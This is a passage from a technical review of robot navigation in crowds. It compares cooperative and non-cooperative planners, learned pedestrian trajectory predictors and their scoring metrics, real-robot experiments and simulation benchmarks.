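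| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The raw percentages overstate the benefit of cooperation, because the non-cooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. Of its 126 runs, 58 were in the densest four of the eight density bands that Trautman and colleagues used, compared with 21 of 108 for the multi-goal planner. The last column adjusts for this by weighting each planner's failure rate in each band by the share of the non-cooperative planner's runs in that band. The adjustment shrinks the multi-goal planner's advantage from more than threefold to about twofold, which is still large, though some bands contain only a handful of runs.

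Trautman was also the operator in every run, so the inventor of the method decided which runs were unsafe.

The non-cooperative robot rarely froze in place. It often tried to creep along the walls, which required more precise steering than it could manage. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed, never needed an emergency stop but froze at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

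People driving the robot by remote control were the upper bound, with no unsafe runs in 85. The conference paper reports that the multi-goal planner performed comparably with them at densities near 1 person per square metre. At best, this is true of travel time, since all five of the planner's runs in the two densest bands were unsafe. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), puts the limit for comparable performance at 0.8 people per square metre.

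### Other ways of planning jointly

Several methods, including interacting Gaussian processes, plan the robot's path and forecast people's paths together. They differ mainly in what they assume about people.

| Method | Assumption about people | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | They make room as readily as the robot does | Some people don't |
| Mixed-strategy game | Each weighs the risk of collision against leaving a preferred path | Real people may make a different trade-off |
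| Bilevel optimisation | Each reacts to the robot according to a fixed rule | The robot relies on a reaction that doesn't come |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | They behave like the simulated crowd | The robot learns to exploit the simulated people, or learns nothing about cooperation |

**Game theory.** *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) criticizes methods that give people and the robot a shared objective, as if one planner were moving everybody. In the paper's model, each party has its own objective, and they cooperate because nobody wants a collision. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no one can do better by changing only their own.

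A pure strategy is one definite path, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to many paths. Suppose a pedestrian will pass on the right 70% of the time. A planner using pure strategies might choose the outcome where both keep right and steer as if it were certain, which Sun and colleagues consider too assertive. A planner using mixed strategies still accounts for the 30% chance that she goes left.

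Sun and colleagues' algorithm starts with a probability distribution over the paths each party would prefer if alone. It then shifts probability away from paths that are likely to collide with the others', and repeats this until the distributions settle. They prove that it reaches a global equilibrium of their game, in which no party could gain by any change to its own strategy, however large. It was also fast enough to run on board a four-legged robot among people. However, the proof doesn't show that pedestrians behave as the game assumes, and Sun and colleagues say there is no consensus on which game describes walking in a crowd.

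*SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses bilevel optimisation, which places one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to find the robot's best path. Each inner problem is to predict how one person would react to that path, using a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). Under ORCA, everyone picks the velocity closest to their preferred one that will avoid a collision in the next few seconds, provided the other party does its share. The software replaces each inner problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy, then solves for the robot's path and people's reactions together.

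Because the robot's path affects the predicted reactions, the robot can plan to influence people. In simulation, it sometimes waited for others to pass and sometimes got them to move out of the way. SICNav also treats avoiding collisions as a strict requirement instead of one penalty among many. But this requirement applies to people's predicted movements, so it protects real people only if they react roughly as ORCA predicts.

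Trautman and colleagues tried a forerunner of ORCA as the robot's controller in the cafeteria but abandoned it as unsuitable. It sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking directly at the robot. They blamed noisy tracking and the method's false assumption that everyone chooses velocities in a set way.

In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) drove a robot with this planner for 6.73 km around a university campus in Munich over 1 hour and 51 minutes. An operator had to take over 49 times, or about once every 140 m. More than half of these takeovers happened on pavements, where the robot couldn't detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the edge, so the count is a poor measure of how well it predicted people. To run in real time, the software modelled only the two people with the shortest time to collision as reacting to the robot,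 and treated everyone else as a stationary obstacle. The robot saw about three people at a time on average, far fewer than in the crowds where planners freeze.

In **reinforcement learning**, the robot learns by trial and error in a simulated crowd. The designer typically rewards reaching the goal and penalises collisions and close approaches. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), the software receives everyone's position, velocity and size, and learns to estimate the total future reward from each situation. It then picks the movement with the best combination of immediate and later reward.

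This method needs no explicit theory of cooperation, but the simulated people follow one, and the robot can learn to exploit it. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for a collision and 2 for a detour. Driving straight at someone then scores better than a detour if she moves out of the way more than 98% of the time. In a simulator where people always move, the robot learns to push through. If one real person in twenty doesn't notice the robot, pushing through loses 5 points on average and the detour would have been better, but the robot had no chance to learn this in the simulator.

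*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the robot invisible to the simulated people, who react only to each other. If they reacted to the robot, it could learn an "extremely aggressive policy" of forcing everyone to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) still uses this safeguard, with 20 simulated people in a 12 m square.

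The safeguard also prevents the robot from learning that real people make room for it, because the people it trains among never react to it. The robot therefore treats people as moving obstacles again. The simulated crowd is also fairly sparse, at 0.14 people per square metre, so success there is weak evidence that the robot would avoid freezing in a lunchtime cafeteria.

A robot could instead estimate how cooperative each person is. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* describes AVOCADO, a method related to ORCA that starts without a fixed split of the avoidance work and adjusts the share it expects from each neighbour based on how that neighbour moves. This seems to me a better default than assuming full cooperation or none, particularly since people do not reliably do their half of the avoiding around robots, as the next section discusses.

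### Legible motion

People can only make room for a robot if they can tell where it is about to go. Legible motion is movement that shows an observer early where the mover is going. It differs from efficient motion, which wastes no time or distance, and from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's intention. Goyal and colleagues express the difference in probabilities:

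- predictable motion maximises P(motion | intention)
- legible motion maximises P(intention | motion)

A legible robot in a corridor would move to one side early so that a person coming toward it knows which side is free. Its path would be slightly longer than that of an efficient robot, which might drive down the middle and swerve just before meeting the person.

To choose such a path, the software has to model what the person infers about the robot. Goyal and colleagues use the noisy-rational model from the previous section with the roles reversed. The person's belief in each intention is proportional to exp(−cost/λ), where the cost measures how badly the robot's movement fits that intention, and λ is larger when the person is less attentive. Suppose the robot moves to its right, and the cost is 0.2 m lower for a pass on the right than for one on the left. With λ = 0.1 m, the odds are e²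 to 1, so the person is 88% sure the robot will pass on the right. If she is reading her phone and λ is 0.4 m, she is only 62% sure. The robot would then need a cost difference of 0.8 m to make her 88% sure.

The main finding of the corridor study described in the first section was that showing the passing side worked better than showing the destination. In a later analysis of the same recordings, the researchers measured how long before their closest point the robot and the person were already on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart, centre to centre, and estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

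| What the robot signalled | Course settled before closest point | Robot's share of avoiding | Competence rating (out of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing side, reinforcing the one already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's likely choice | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, picked at random and then fixed | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
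| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

When the robot signalled which side it would pass on, people had about a second more to pass comfortably. Signalling its destination didn't help, because the most efficient path to the far end of a corridor is also the one that shows the destination most clearly, so the robot drove down the middle.

Even in the best version, people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding, so "cooperative" collision avoidance in this corridor mostly meant that people walked round the robot. The robot's top speed of 0.33 m/s probably limited how much it could contribute.

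The random version helps to separate the effect of a clear signal from the effect of following custom. Participants had a preferred side, and 69% of all encounters ended with a pass on that side. The robot that picked a side at random chose the preferred one only about half the time, yet people settled on a course much earlier with it than with the robot that signalled nothing. But they didn't rate it as more competent, and some complained that it failed to adapt to them. An early signal seems to make passing smoother, but people's opinion of the robot also depends on whether it responds to them.

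Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, and the answers did not differ significantly between versions. So the evidence that people recognized the robot's intention earlier comes from how they walked.

The second study tested distraction. Another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met the two adaptive versions of the robot and the one that signalled nothing. They walked more slowly than the undistracted group, at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11, and reported about twice the mental demand.

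Legible motion still helped. People settled on a course 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point with the two adaptive versions, compared with 0.81 seconds without a signal. They also changed speed less abruptly around the version that reinforced the emerging side than around the robot without a signal. But they no longer rated the three robots differently. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that distraction would make legible motion more valuable, but found no evidence of this.

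Legible motion changed how distracted people walked, but a designer who relied on their questionnaires would conclude that it made no difference. Participants in both studies were mostly students in their twenties, and they took part one at a time. In a crowd, a movement that is clear to one person may confuse another.

### Avoiding, ignoring and approaching

The planners above allow people to give way or carry on. Some people do neither and walk up to the robot.

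Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) recorded this in the PeRoI dataset, which their paper, *Pedestrians and Robots*, calls RPI. An overhead camera filmed two outdoor areas for a total of 142 hours and captured 18,669 trajectories. Most were recorded with no robot present, 2,948 with a stationary robot, and 260 while an operator drove a four-legged robot around.

| Robot | Approached | Avoided | Neither |
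| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial platform, stationary | 1.6% | 34.0% | 64% |
| Household assistance robot, stationary | 4.4% | 27.2% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, stationary | 7.8% | 26.4% | 66% |
| Four-legged robot, moving | 8.0% | 26.1% | 66% |

About two-thirds of people showed no clear reaction, and the type of robot affected how the rest reacted. The four-legged robot attracted nearly five times as many people as the industrial one. Whether the robot was moving made almost no difference, though an 8% share in the moving case is only about twenty people.

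These percentages come from software that labelled a person as approaching if they were within 3 m of the robot and heading towards it, and as avoiding if they were turning away from it. Someone whose normal route led past the robot could therefore count as approaching. But the researchers also discarded trajectories that contained loops or were shorter than 3.5 m. A person who walked up to the robot, circled it and went back might well be missing, so the data probably undercount the most curious people.

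Agrawal and colleagues used the recordings to build simulated pedestrians who can avoid the robot, ignore it, or temporarily make it their destination. The third group is a problem for the joint planners in this section. In interacting Gaussian processes, for example, closeness always makes a combination of paths less likely, so the software keeps forecasting that an approaching person will turn away. (Children are often drawn to robots, which makes this more than an adult curiosity.)

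A customer in the Caltech cafeteria came to inspect the robot as it was starting up. The robot stopped and turned on the spot to look for a clear path. The customer noticed and moved round with it, always staying directly in front.

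## How accurate are learned predictors, and does accuracy help the robot?

The planners in the previous section mostly forecast people's movement with rules written by a designer. Since 2016, many researchers have instead trained neural networks on recordings of pedestrians, and scores on the standard tests have improved greatly. But experiments with real robots have so far found that better scores have little benefit for driving.

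### From 3.2 seconds of walking to a forecast

In *Social LSTM*, Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016) built the predictor that *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025), a review, treats as the start of deep learning in this field. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. Social LSTM runs one copy of the same network for each person in the scene, in steps of 0.4 seconds:

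1. Each copy takes in its person's current position and updates the hidden state, a list of 128 numbers that reflects how the person has been moving.
2. The software lays a grid over the floor around each person and adds up the hidden states of any neighbours in each cell. The filled grid is an extra input to that person's network at the next step.
3. The network turns the hidden state into a probability distribution for the person's next position. Five numbers describe it: two for the centre, two for the spread and one for the correlation between the two directions.

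Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the real next positions. In the standard test, the network receives 3.2 seconds of real positions and predicts the next 4.8 seconds step by step, using its own predictions as input for later steps. An error in an early step therefore carries over into later ones.

The usual test is ETH/UCY, five sets of overhead recordings from places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. They contain fewer than 2,000 people altogether, which is very little data for a modern network. Researchers train the network on four sets and test it on the fifth, so the test is always in a place that was not in the training data.

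Alahi and colleagues reported an average error of 0.27 for Social LSTM and 0.44 for the same network without neighbours. A simpler version, whose grid recorded only where the neighbours stood, scored 0.28, so sharing the hidden states barely reduced the error. They defined the error as a mean square, so these figures aren't comparable with the ADE figures below. Two years later, in *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) reran both networks and found no benefit from the grid, with an ADE of 0.72 m with neighbours and 0.70 m without. Social LSTM's forecasts also sometimes have people walking into each other, according to *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025).

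### Several futures at once

A network that outputs a single path tends to average the possible paths, so if half of pedestrians pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, it may predict a path through the pillar.

Gupta and colleagues' own predictor, Social GAN, generates many paths instead. One network, the generator, turns the observed tracks and some random numbers into a path. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell generated paths from recorded ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Different random numbers should give different futures, but the researchers found that the paths came out nearly the same. They therefore added a "variety loss":

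L = min over k of ‖Y − Ŷₖ‖

Here Y is the path the person took and Ŷₖ is the k-th generated path. If the generator produces 20 paths for each scene, this part of the training penalises only the one closest to Y. The other 19 can go anywhere as long as the discriminator classifies them as realistic, so the generator learns to produce varied paths.

Newer predictors handle neighbours with a transformer, a network that calculates how much weight to give each person in the scene when forecasting any one of them. This needs no grid, and someone far away can count as much as someone close by. *MoFlow* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines a transformer with flow matching, which starts from random noise and shifts it in small steps until it forms plausible paths. MoFlow produces 20 futures together, which helps keep them from duplicating each other, and its training again rewards only the closest.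 The full process takes 100 steps, but Fu and colleagues also trained a second network that produces much the same results in one step, which makes it 100 times faster and much more practical for a robot.

Social GAN's best version had an ADE of 0.58 m on ETH/UCY, and MoFlow had 0.20 m. The two papers used different versions of the recordings, so the real improvement may be larger or smaller. Most of the improvement had happened by 2022, when a diffusion model called MID scored 0.21 m. Fu and colleagues say results on ETH/UCY have reached a plateau, partly because the dataset is small. They made more progress on recordings of professional basketball, where players change direction constantly. There, ADE over four seconds fell from 0.96 m with MID to 0.70 m with MoFlow.

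### The best of 20 forecasts

All of the Social GAN and MoFlow scores above are for the best of 20 forecasts. The software makes 20 predictions, the researchers compare each with what the person did, and only the closest counts:

minADE₂₀ = the lowest ADE among the 20 forecasts

The reason is that a recording shows only one of the things a person might have done, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains. If she passed the pillar on the left, a forecast that she would pass on the right may still have been reasonable, and penalising the predictor for including it would be unfair.

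However, nobody can tell which forecast is closest until the person has finished walking, and the robot has to act before then. In Gupta and colleagues' results, Social GAN had an ADE of 0.74 m with one forecast per person, slightly worse than the plain LSTM. Keeping the best of 20 forecasts from the same network lowered the ADE to 0.67 m, and training the network with the variety loss lowered it further to 0.58 m.

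A predictor with no knowledge of people can benefit in the same way. Suppose a woman walks in a straight line at 1.2 m/s, and the software predicts her speed correctly but adds a random angle to her direction, with a standard deviation of 25°. A single forecast will miss by about 1.1 m on average over 4.8 seconds. Out of 20 forecasts, one will probably point almost exactly the right way, so the best-of-20 error is about 8 cm. A robot given all 20 forecasts would have to treat most of the space in front of her as occupied.

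Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a constant velocity model on ETH/UCY in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. The plain model had an ADE of 0.39 m. When they varied its predicted directions by random angles, which contained no information about the pedestrians, and scored only the best of 20 predictions, the ADE fell to 0.28 m. An improved version of Social GAN had an ADE of 0.32 m.

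Extra forecasts can also do harm. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) gives the example of someone walking along the pavement. If one unlikely forecast has her crossing the road, a self-driving car may have to react to it. The best-of-20 score doesn't penalize this.

For a robot that acts on one forecast, the error of the most likely forecast is more informative than that of the best one. In *Legs Over Arms* (2026), which uses recordings made from a robot's own viewpoint, the basic predictor's most likely forecast was off by 0.71 m and its best by 0.39 m. Adding the positions of upper-body joints reduced the best forecast's error to 0.38 m but increased the most likely one's to 0.83 m. Adding leg joints instead reduced both errors, to 0.34 m for the best forecast and 0.61 m for the most likely.

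Researchers can also measure how much probability a predictor assigned to the path the person actually took, which penalises predictions that are spread too widely. But many current networks output a fixed set of paths, as *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) notes, so they don't provide a full probability distribution over paths. Best-of-20 scoring has affected how researchers build predictors as well as how they rank them.

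### Constant velocity as a competitor

The random angles were a side experiment. Schöller and colleagues' main result was that plain constant velocity, which uses only the last two positions, beat every other predictor they tested that made a single forecast. Its ADE of 0.39 m compares with 0.44 and 0.45 m for two leading neural networks and 0.99 m for a plain LSTM. (The errors are lower than in Gupta and colleagues' tests partly because people who soon left the scene also counted, which shortens the average forecast.)

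They then tried to find out why the networks did so badly, and ran three tests on two of them.

In the Hotel recordings, most people walk up and down the picture, while in the other four sets most walk across it. A simple network trained on the other four had an error of 1.59 m on Hotel. The error fell to 0.45 m when the researchers gave the network movements instead of absolute positions, and to 0.30 m when they also rotated the training paths at random. The network had learned which way people walk in particular videos, which did not help it predict paths in a new place.

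Cutting the input from the full motion history to only the latest movement barely changed accuracy. The average displacement error (ADE) fell from 0.42 to 0.41 m for one network and from 0.41 to 0.40 m for the other. People's successive steps are so similar that the older ones add little information.

Adding the recent tracks of the 12 nearest people made both networks worse. Even with these neighbours' true future positions, which no robot could have, the networks did no better than with no information about neighbours.

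Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are too complex to predict and usually don't affect people's paths much. I find the second claim more convincing than the first, because interactions barely affect an error averaged over ETH/UCY. Suppose one walker in 20 swerves to avoid somebody, and the swerve adds 1 m to the constant-velocity model's error. A network that predicted every swerve perfectly would lower the overall ADE by only 5 cm, but those swerves are when a robot most needs a forecast.

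Later results are mixed. On best-of-20 scores, MoFlow beats constant velocity with random angles on all five ETH/UCY datasets, so the best networks probably lead on that benchmark now. They should also do better where people turn at predictable places. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), a model that had learned the usual routes included a person's final location among its predictions 95% of the time, against 39% for constant velocity, though that measure favors models that can predict several locations. But designers still use constant velocity. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), for example, uses it to forecast anyone on a straight path.

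### Streets without signals

ETH/UCY consists mostly of people walking calmly in straight lines. Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) tested predictors in much less orderly traffic in *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*. They recorded over 100 hours of driving in a dense South Asian city with a camera on the front of a car, and labelled about 5,000 pedestrians. Many of the streets have no signals, crosswalks or pavements, and drivers seldom give way. Pedestrians often hesitate, stop or turn back after starting to cross.

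The researchers tested two kinds of predictor. Intention predictors used half a second of video to predict whether a person would cross the road in the next second or two. Their score is the AUC, the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen crosser as more likely to cross than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so guessing would score 0.5. Trajectory predictors forecast where the person would appear in the picture over the next 1.5 seconds. The comparison datasets, PIE and JAAD, come from streets with signals and marked crossings.

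| Predictor | Measure | PIE | JAAD | IDD-PeD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCPA | Intention, AUC | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| MaskPCPA | Intention, AUC | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| SGNet | Trajectory, squared pixels (best of 20) | 88 | 197 | 310 |

MaskPCPA was at least as good as PCPA on the orderly streets but much worse on the Indian streets, so a ranking from one kind of street may not hold on another. SGNet's squared error was 3.5 times as high on the Indian streets as on PIE, so its typical error nearly doubled, from about 9 to 18 pixels.

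The explanation includes differences in camera motion as well as people's behaviour. The car in IDD-PeD had a median speed of 30 km/h, while in many PIE frames the car was standing still. Pedestrians shift more in the picture when the car is moving, even if they walk the same way. Darkness also lowered PCPA's AUC from 0.74 to 0.65.

A comparison within IDD-PeD is better evidence about people. When the pedestrian and the car were reacting to each other, SGNet's squared error was 581, compared with 227 when they weren't. This is the effect that an average over calm walkers hides. It also matters for robots on pavements, which have no signals either and move among people who react to them. (A later section compares forecast errors across five countries.)

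### Better forecasts on a real robot

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested Social GAN on a self-balancing robot that moved at up to 0.8 m/s in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m. The robot used model predictive control with one of three types of prediction: constant velocity, a single Social GAN forecast or 20 Social GAN forecasts. In the cooperative condition, three people walked naturally between the corners of the space. In the aggressive condition, one person walked straight ahead without trying to avoid the robot. In the distracted condition, one person crossed the space and then quickly turned back.

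| Forecast | ADE, cooperative | ADE, aggressive | ADE, distracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.33 m | 0.46 m |
| Social GAN, one forecast | 0.36 m | 0.39 m | 0.50 m |
| Social GAN, best of 20 | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.35 m |

Poddar and colleagues expected the more accurate predictor to make the robot safer or faster, but they found no significant difference in its distance from people or its time to reach the goal. They suggest that even the best forecasts weren't good enough for such a small space, where errors often approached 1 m.

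The scoring may be another reason. The last row of the table counts only the closest of 20 forecasts, but the robot couldn't identify that one in advance, so its planner averaged the cost over all of them. When the same network made a single forecast, it was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three conditions. The forecasts the robot used may therefore have been little better than the simple ones.

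Several participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN. The study had no questionnaire to test this and only 10 or 20 trials per combination of predictor and condition.

### Eighty people, two robots and five predictors

The tower-building experiment by Stratton and colleagues, introduced in the first section, was designed to answer the question properly. Forty people took part at the University of Michigan and 40 at a laboratory in Toulouse. Each pair carried coloured blocks between six small tables around the edge of the room, so they kept crossing paths with each other and with the robot, which visited the tables as if checking on progress. The Michigan robot was a Stretch, which weighs 24.5 kg, and the Toulouse robot was a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg.

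The controller was the same throughout, with the same penalties and settings. Only the forecast changed between trials:

- **No prediction:** the robot ignored people completely.
- **Static:** everyone would stay where they were.
- **Constant velocity:** everyone would keep their present speed and direction.
- **Human Scene Transformer (HST):** a neural network trained on one of the ETH/UCY sets forecast everyone's movement, with the robot included as one more person.
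- **CoHAN:** a cooperative planner worked out paths for the people and the robot together, on the assumption that they share the avoiding.

HST can produce 20 futures, but the controller used one path from the most likely future. HST's score therefore measures the forecast the robot acted on.

| Forecast | ADE, Michigan | ADE, Toulouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
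| HST | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant velocity had the lowest error at both sites. In Michigan, CoHAN was less accurate than assuming that everyone stood still.

The researchers measured productivity in goals reached per second for the people and the robot, and averaged the two for the team. Lower ADE was associated with slightly lower productivity at both sites, for the people and for the team, although the researchers had predicted that better forecasts would raise team productivity. As with discomfort, ADE had no significant relation to the workload that people reported.

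The robot that ignored people beat both HST and CoHAN on team productivity. It took direct routes and reached more of its own goals than it did with any of the forecasts. The result also depends partly on the scoring, which counted each of the robot's visits to a table as much as a person's delivery of a block. A warehouse manager who cared mainly about the people's work might give the robot's visits less weight.

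Among the robots that used a forecast, people walked most smoothly around the one using HST, which also received the most favourable comments. One participant thought a human was driving it by remote control. The robot using CoHAN's forecast caused more discomfort than the one using constant velocity, and people took less direct routes around it than around any other version. The choice of predictor therefore affected people, but ADE was a poor guide to which one they would prefer.

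Every forecast in the table missed by 0.9 m or more, in a room 3.5 m across, so these results don't show that accuracy is useless. A predictor that missed by 0.2 m might well improve the robot's driving, but nobody has tested one under these conditions.

### The same error in opposite directions

The first section's example showed that forecasts with equal ADE can differ in how useful they are for choosing a side, and the same is true for timing. Suppose a woman walking at 1.2 m/s is 3.6 m from the point where her path crosses the robot's. She will get there in 3 seconds, but the robot, at 0.3 m/s, needs 4 seconds to get across and out of her way.

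| Forecast of her speed | Predicted arrival | ADE over 4.8 s | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 m/s | 4.5 s | 1.04 m | Sets off and is still in her way when she arrives |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.25 s | 1.04 m | Lets her go first and loses a few seconds |

Both forecasts are wrong by 0.4 m/s, so they have the same ADE and the same FDE (1.92 m), but only the first leads the robot to block her. Frequent replanning would help if the estimate of her speed improved on the way, but by then the robot may already be in front of her.

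Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with equal ADE varied widely in their speed errors, even when the ADE was low. An average over thousands of forecasts mixes harmless errors with harmful ones. This is a good reason to judge the whole robot as well as its predictor, as the benchmarks in the next section do.

### People who didn't give way

To see why the cooperative methods did no better, Stratton and colleagues estimated who acted to avoid collisions. Their measure, called responsibility, is positive if someone's movement helps prevent a coming collision, zero if it has no effect, and negative if it makes the collision more direct.

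| Site | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

The robot did significantly more of the avoiding at both sites. In Michigan, people on average moved slightly towards a collision, and they sometimes reached around the robot to pick up or place a block. The robot then got stuck beside the table, in the way of the person trying to use it.

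CoHAN assumes that people and the robot do equal shares of the work of avoiding each other, so its forecasts should be least accurate where people don't do their share. The ADE table fits this explanation. CoHAN's error was 0.56 m higher in Michigan than in Toulouse, while no other forecast's error differed by more than 0.22 m between the two sites. HST may have done better because its training recordings include people who don't cooperate.

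In the corridor study by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding. They only had to walk to the other end, and they could easily step aside. The tower-builders had to reach a particular table, and the robot was often next to it. The two studies also measured avoidance differently. Together, they suggest that any fixed assumption about how much people will cooperate is likely to be wrong in some settings.

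The researchers suspect that the robot's size mattered, because a small robot is easier to ignore than a large one. But the two sites also differed in their participants' ages and probably in culture, so the study can't separate these causes. The researchers hadn't set out to test responsibility, so that analysis was exploratory.

The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. None was older than 29 in Michigan or 39 in Toulouse, and most had experience with robots. The robots moved at 0.3 m/s, slow enough that a person could usually walk round one that had made a wrong prediction.

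### A faster robot in a corridor

*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, July 2026) tested a faster robot, with a top speed of 2.0 m/s. Ten young men each walked towards it 20 times along a hall 3.2 m wide. The robot's controller used the social force model, which treats the goal as a force pulling the robot forward and walls and people as forces pushing it away.

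The four versions differed in whether the push from a person depended on distance or time to collision, and in whether the software used its present value or an average over the next two seconds. The software calculated the average by assuming that both parties would keep their present velocities.

Switching from distance to time to collision made the robot slow down earlier, move more slowly near the person, and keep a longer minimum time to collision. Adding the two-second forecast changed little. With the distance-based force, the robot's path was less sharply curved and participants tended to rate it as smoother, but none of the four ratings (comfort, smoothness, distance and speed) changed significantly.

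This may be partly because time to collision already assumes constant velocity, so averaging over the next two seconds on the same assumption adds little information. The result is therefore stronger evidence about this way of adding prediction than about prediction in general, and a learned predictor might have done better or worse. The participants were also mechanical engineering recruits who already trusted robots, and each met the robot alone.

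The versions based on time to collision nearly stopped just before reaching the person. This was safe, but some participants took it as a sign that the robot didn't know what to do and felt less comfortable.

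## What do social navigation benchmarks measure?

A forecast's ADE is a poor guide to how well a robot will drive with it, so researchers also test whole robots. A benchmark is a fixed set of situations and scores that lets different teams compare their results. The people in it can be recordings, simulations, volunteers or members of the public, and this choice affects what the benchmark can measure.

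### Recorded people

In a replay test, a simulated robot drives through a recording of real pedestrians. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe one, used by Trautman and Krause, in which the software removes one pedestrian from the recording, gives the robot her start and end points, and leaves everyone else's movements unchanged. At least one route through the crowd must exist, because the removed pedestrian walked it.

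However, the others made room for her, and they won't for the robot. Suppose two friends walk 1 m apart, and all bodies are again discs with a radius of 0.3 m, so the gap is 0.4 m. Four seconds into the recording, each friend steps 0.2 m aside, the gap widens to 0.8 m, and the woman walks through. The robot is slower and arrives at six seconds, after the friends have closed the gap. In a real corridor, they would probably step aside again. In the replay, they walk straight into the robot, and the software records a collision.

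Replay therefore favours planners that treat people as moving obstacles over those that rely on cooperation, because replayed people don't react to the robot. It could reverse the result from the Caltech cafeteria, where the multi-goal cooperative planner needed emergency stops far less often than the non-cooperative one.

Replay can also make a robot look better than it is. Singamaneni and colleagues point out that people don't perceive a robot the way they perceive another person, so someone who would have stopped to stare at the robot walks calmly past in the recording. Recordings made around robots contain some of this missing behaviour. In *PeRoI* (2025), additional training on such recordings improved an existing predictor in most tests.

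### Simulated people

Simulated people can react to a robot, but the result then depends on the rule that moves them. Mavrogiannis and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations where a robot and between 5 and 49 people crossed a circular space. They included two deliberately crude robots. One had no sensor data, and the other drove straight at its goal and stopped whenever it got within 0.2 m of someone.

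In one version, the simulated people followed ORCA, a rule under which each party does its share of the avoiding. The blind robot and the stop-and-go robot both crossed much faster than a robot that used ORCA itself, at every crowd density, which makes this version a poor test of social navigation. In the other version, people followed the social force model, and the blind robot collided in more than 70% of cases, while the stop-and-go robot failed to get across once the density exceeded 0.2 people per square metre.

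The simulated crowd also affected what robots learned. Those trained on examples from ORCA crowds were more cautious, while those trained on social-force crowds were faster but collided more often.

### Volunteers and the public

In a laboratory, researchers can stage the same encounter many times, change one thing about the robot, and ask people what they thought. But the setting, the instructions, and familiarity with the robot all alter how people behave. Francis and colleagues report several cases of robots that had a good safety record around their developers and then collided with visitors. This was probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

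Field trials involve passers-by who haven't agreed to help, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to stage. They are also expensive and potentially dangerous, and no encounter can be run twice. Francis and colleagues recommend that researchers find a common problem in the field, define it as a scenario, and then test solutions in the laboratory. They deliberately define scenarios loosely. In "frontal approach", for instance, a robot and a person meet head-on in a space wide enough to pass, and the encounter still counts if the person stops to answer a phone.

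### Four benchmark suites

Most benchmark suites run in simulation, where tests are cheap and repeatable. Francis and colleagues describe these four, among others:

| Suite | Simulated people | Places | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SocNavBench | Replayed from the ETH and UCY recordings | 5 selected environments | Quality of path and motion, interaction with pedestrians |
| SEANavBench | Replayed, or moved by social forces | Indoor and outdoor | A variety, including SocNavBench's |
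| HuNavSim | Social forces plus a choice of reactions to the robot | House, café, warehouse | A variety, all calculated |
| iGibson challenge | ORCA | 15 homes | Success weighted by time, personal space compliance |

SocNavBench compares a new planner with three established ones and with a robot that ignores pedestrians. SEANavBench runs SocNavBench inside SEAN 2.0, a simulator with realistic graphics, and lets teams upload their code. HuNavSim can make a simulated person indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive towards the robot. A designer can then check whether a planner that copes with indifferent people gets stuck when a curious one walks up to the robot.

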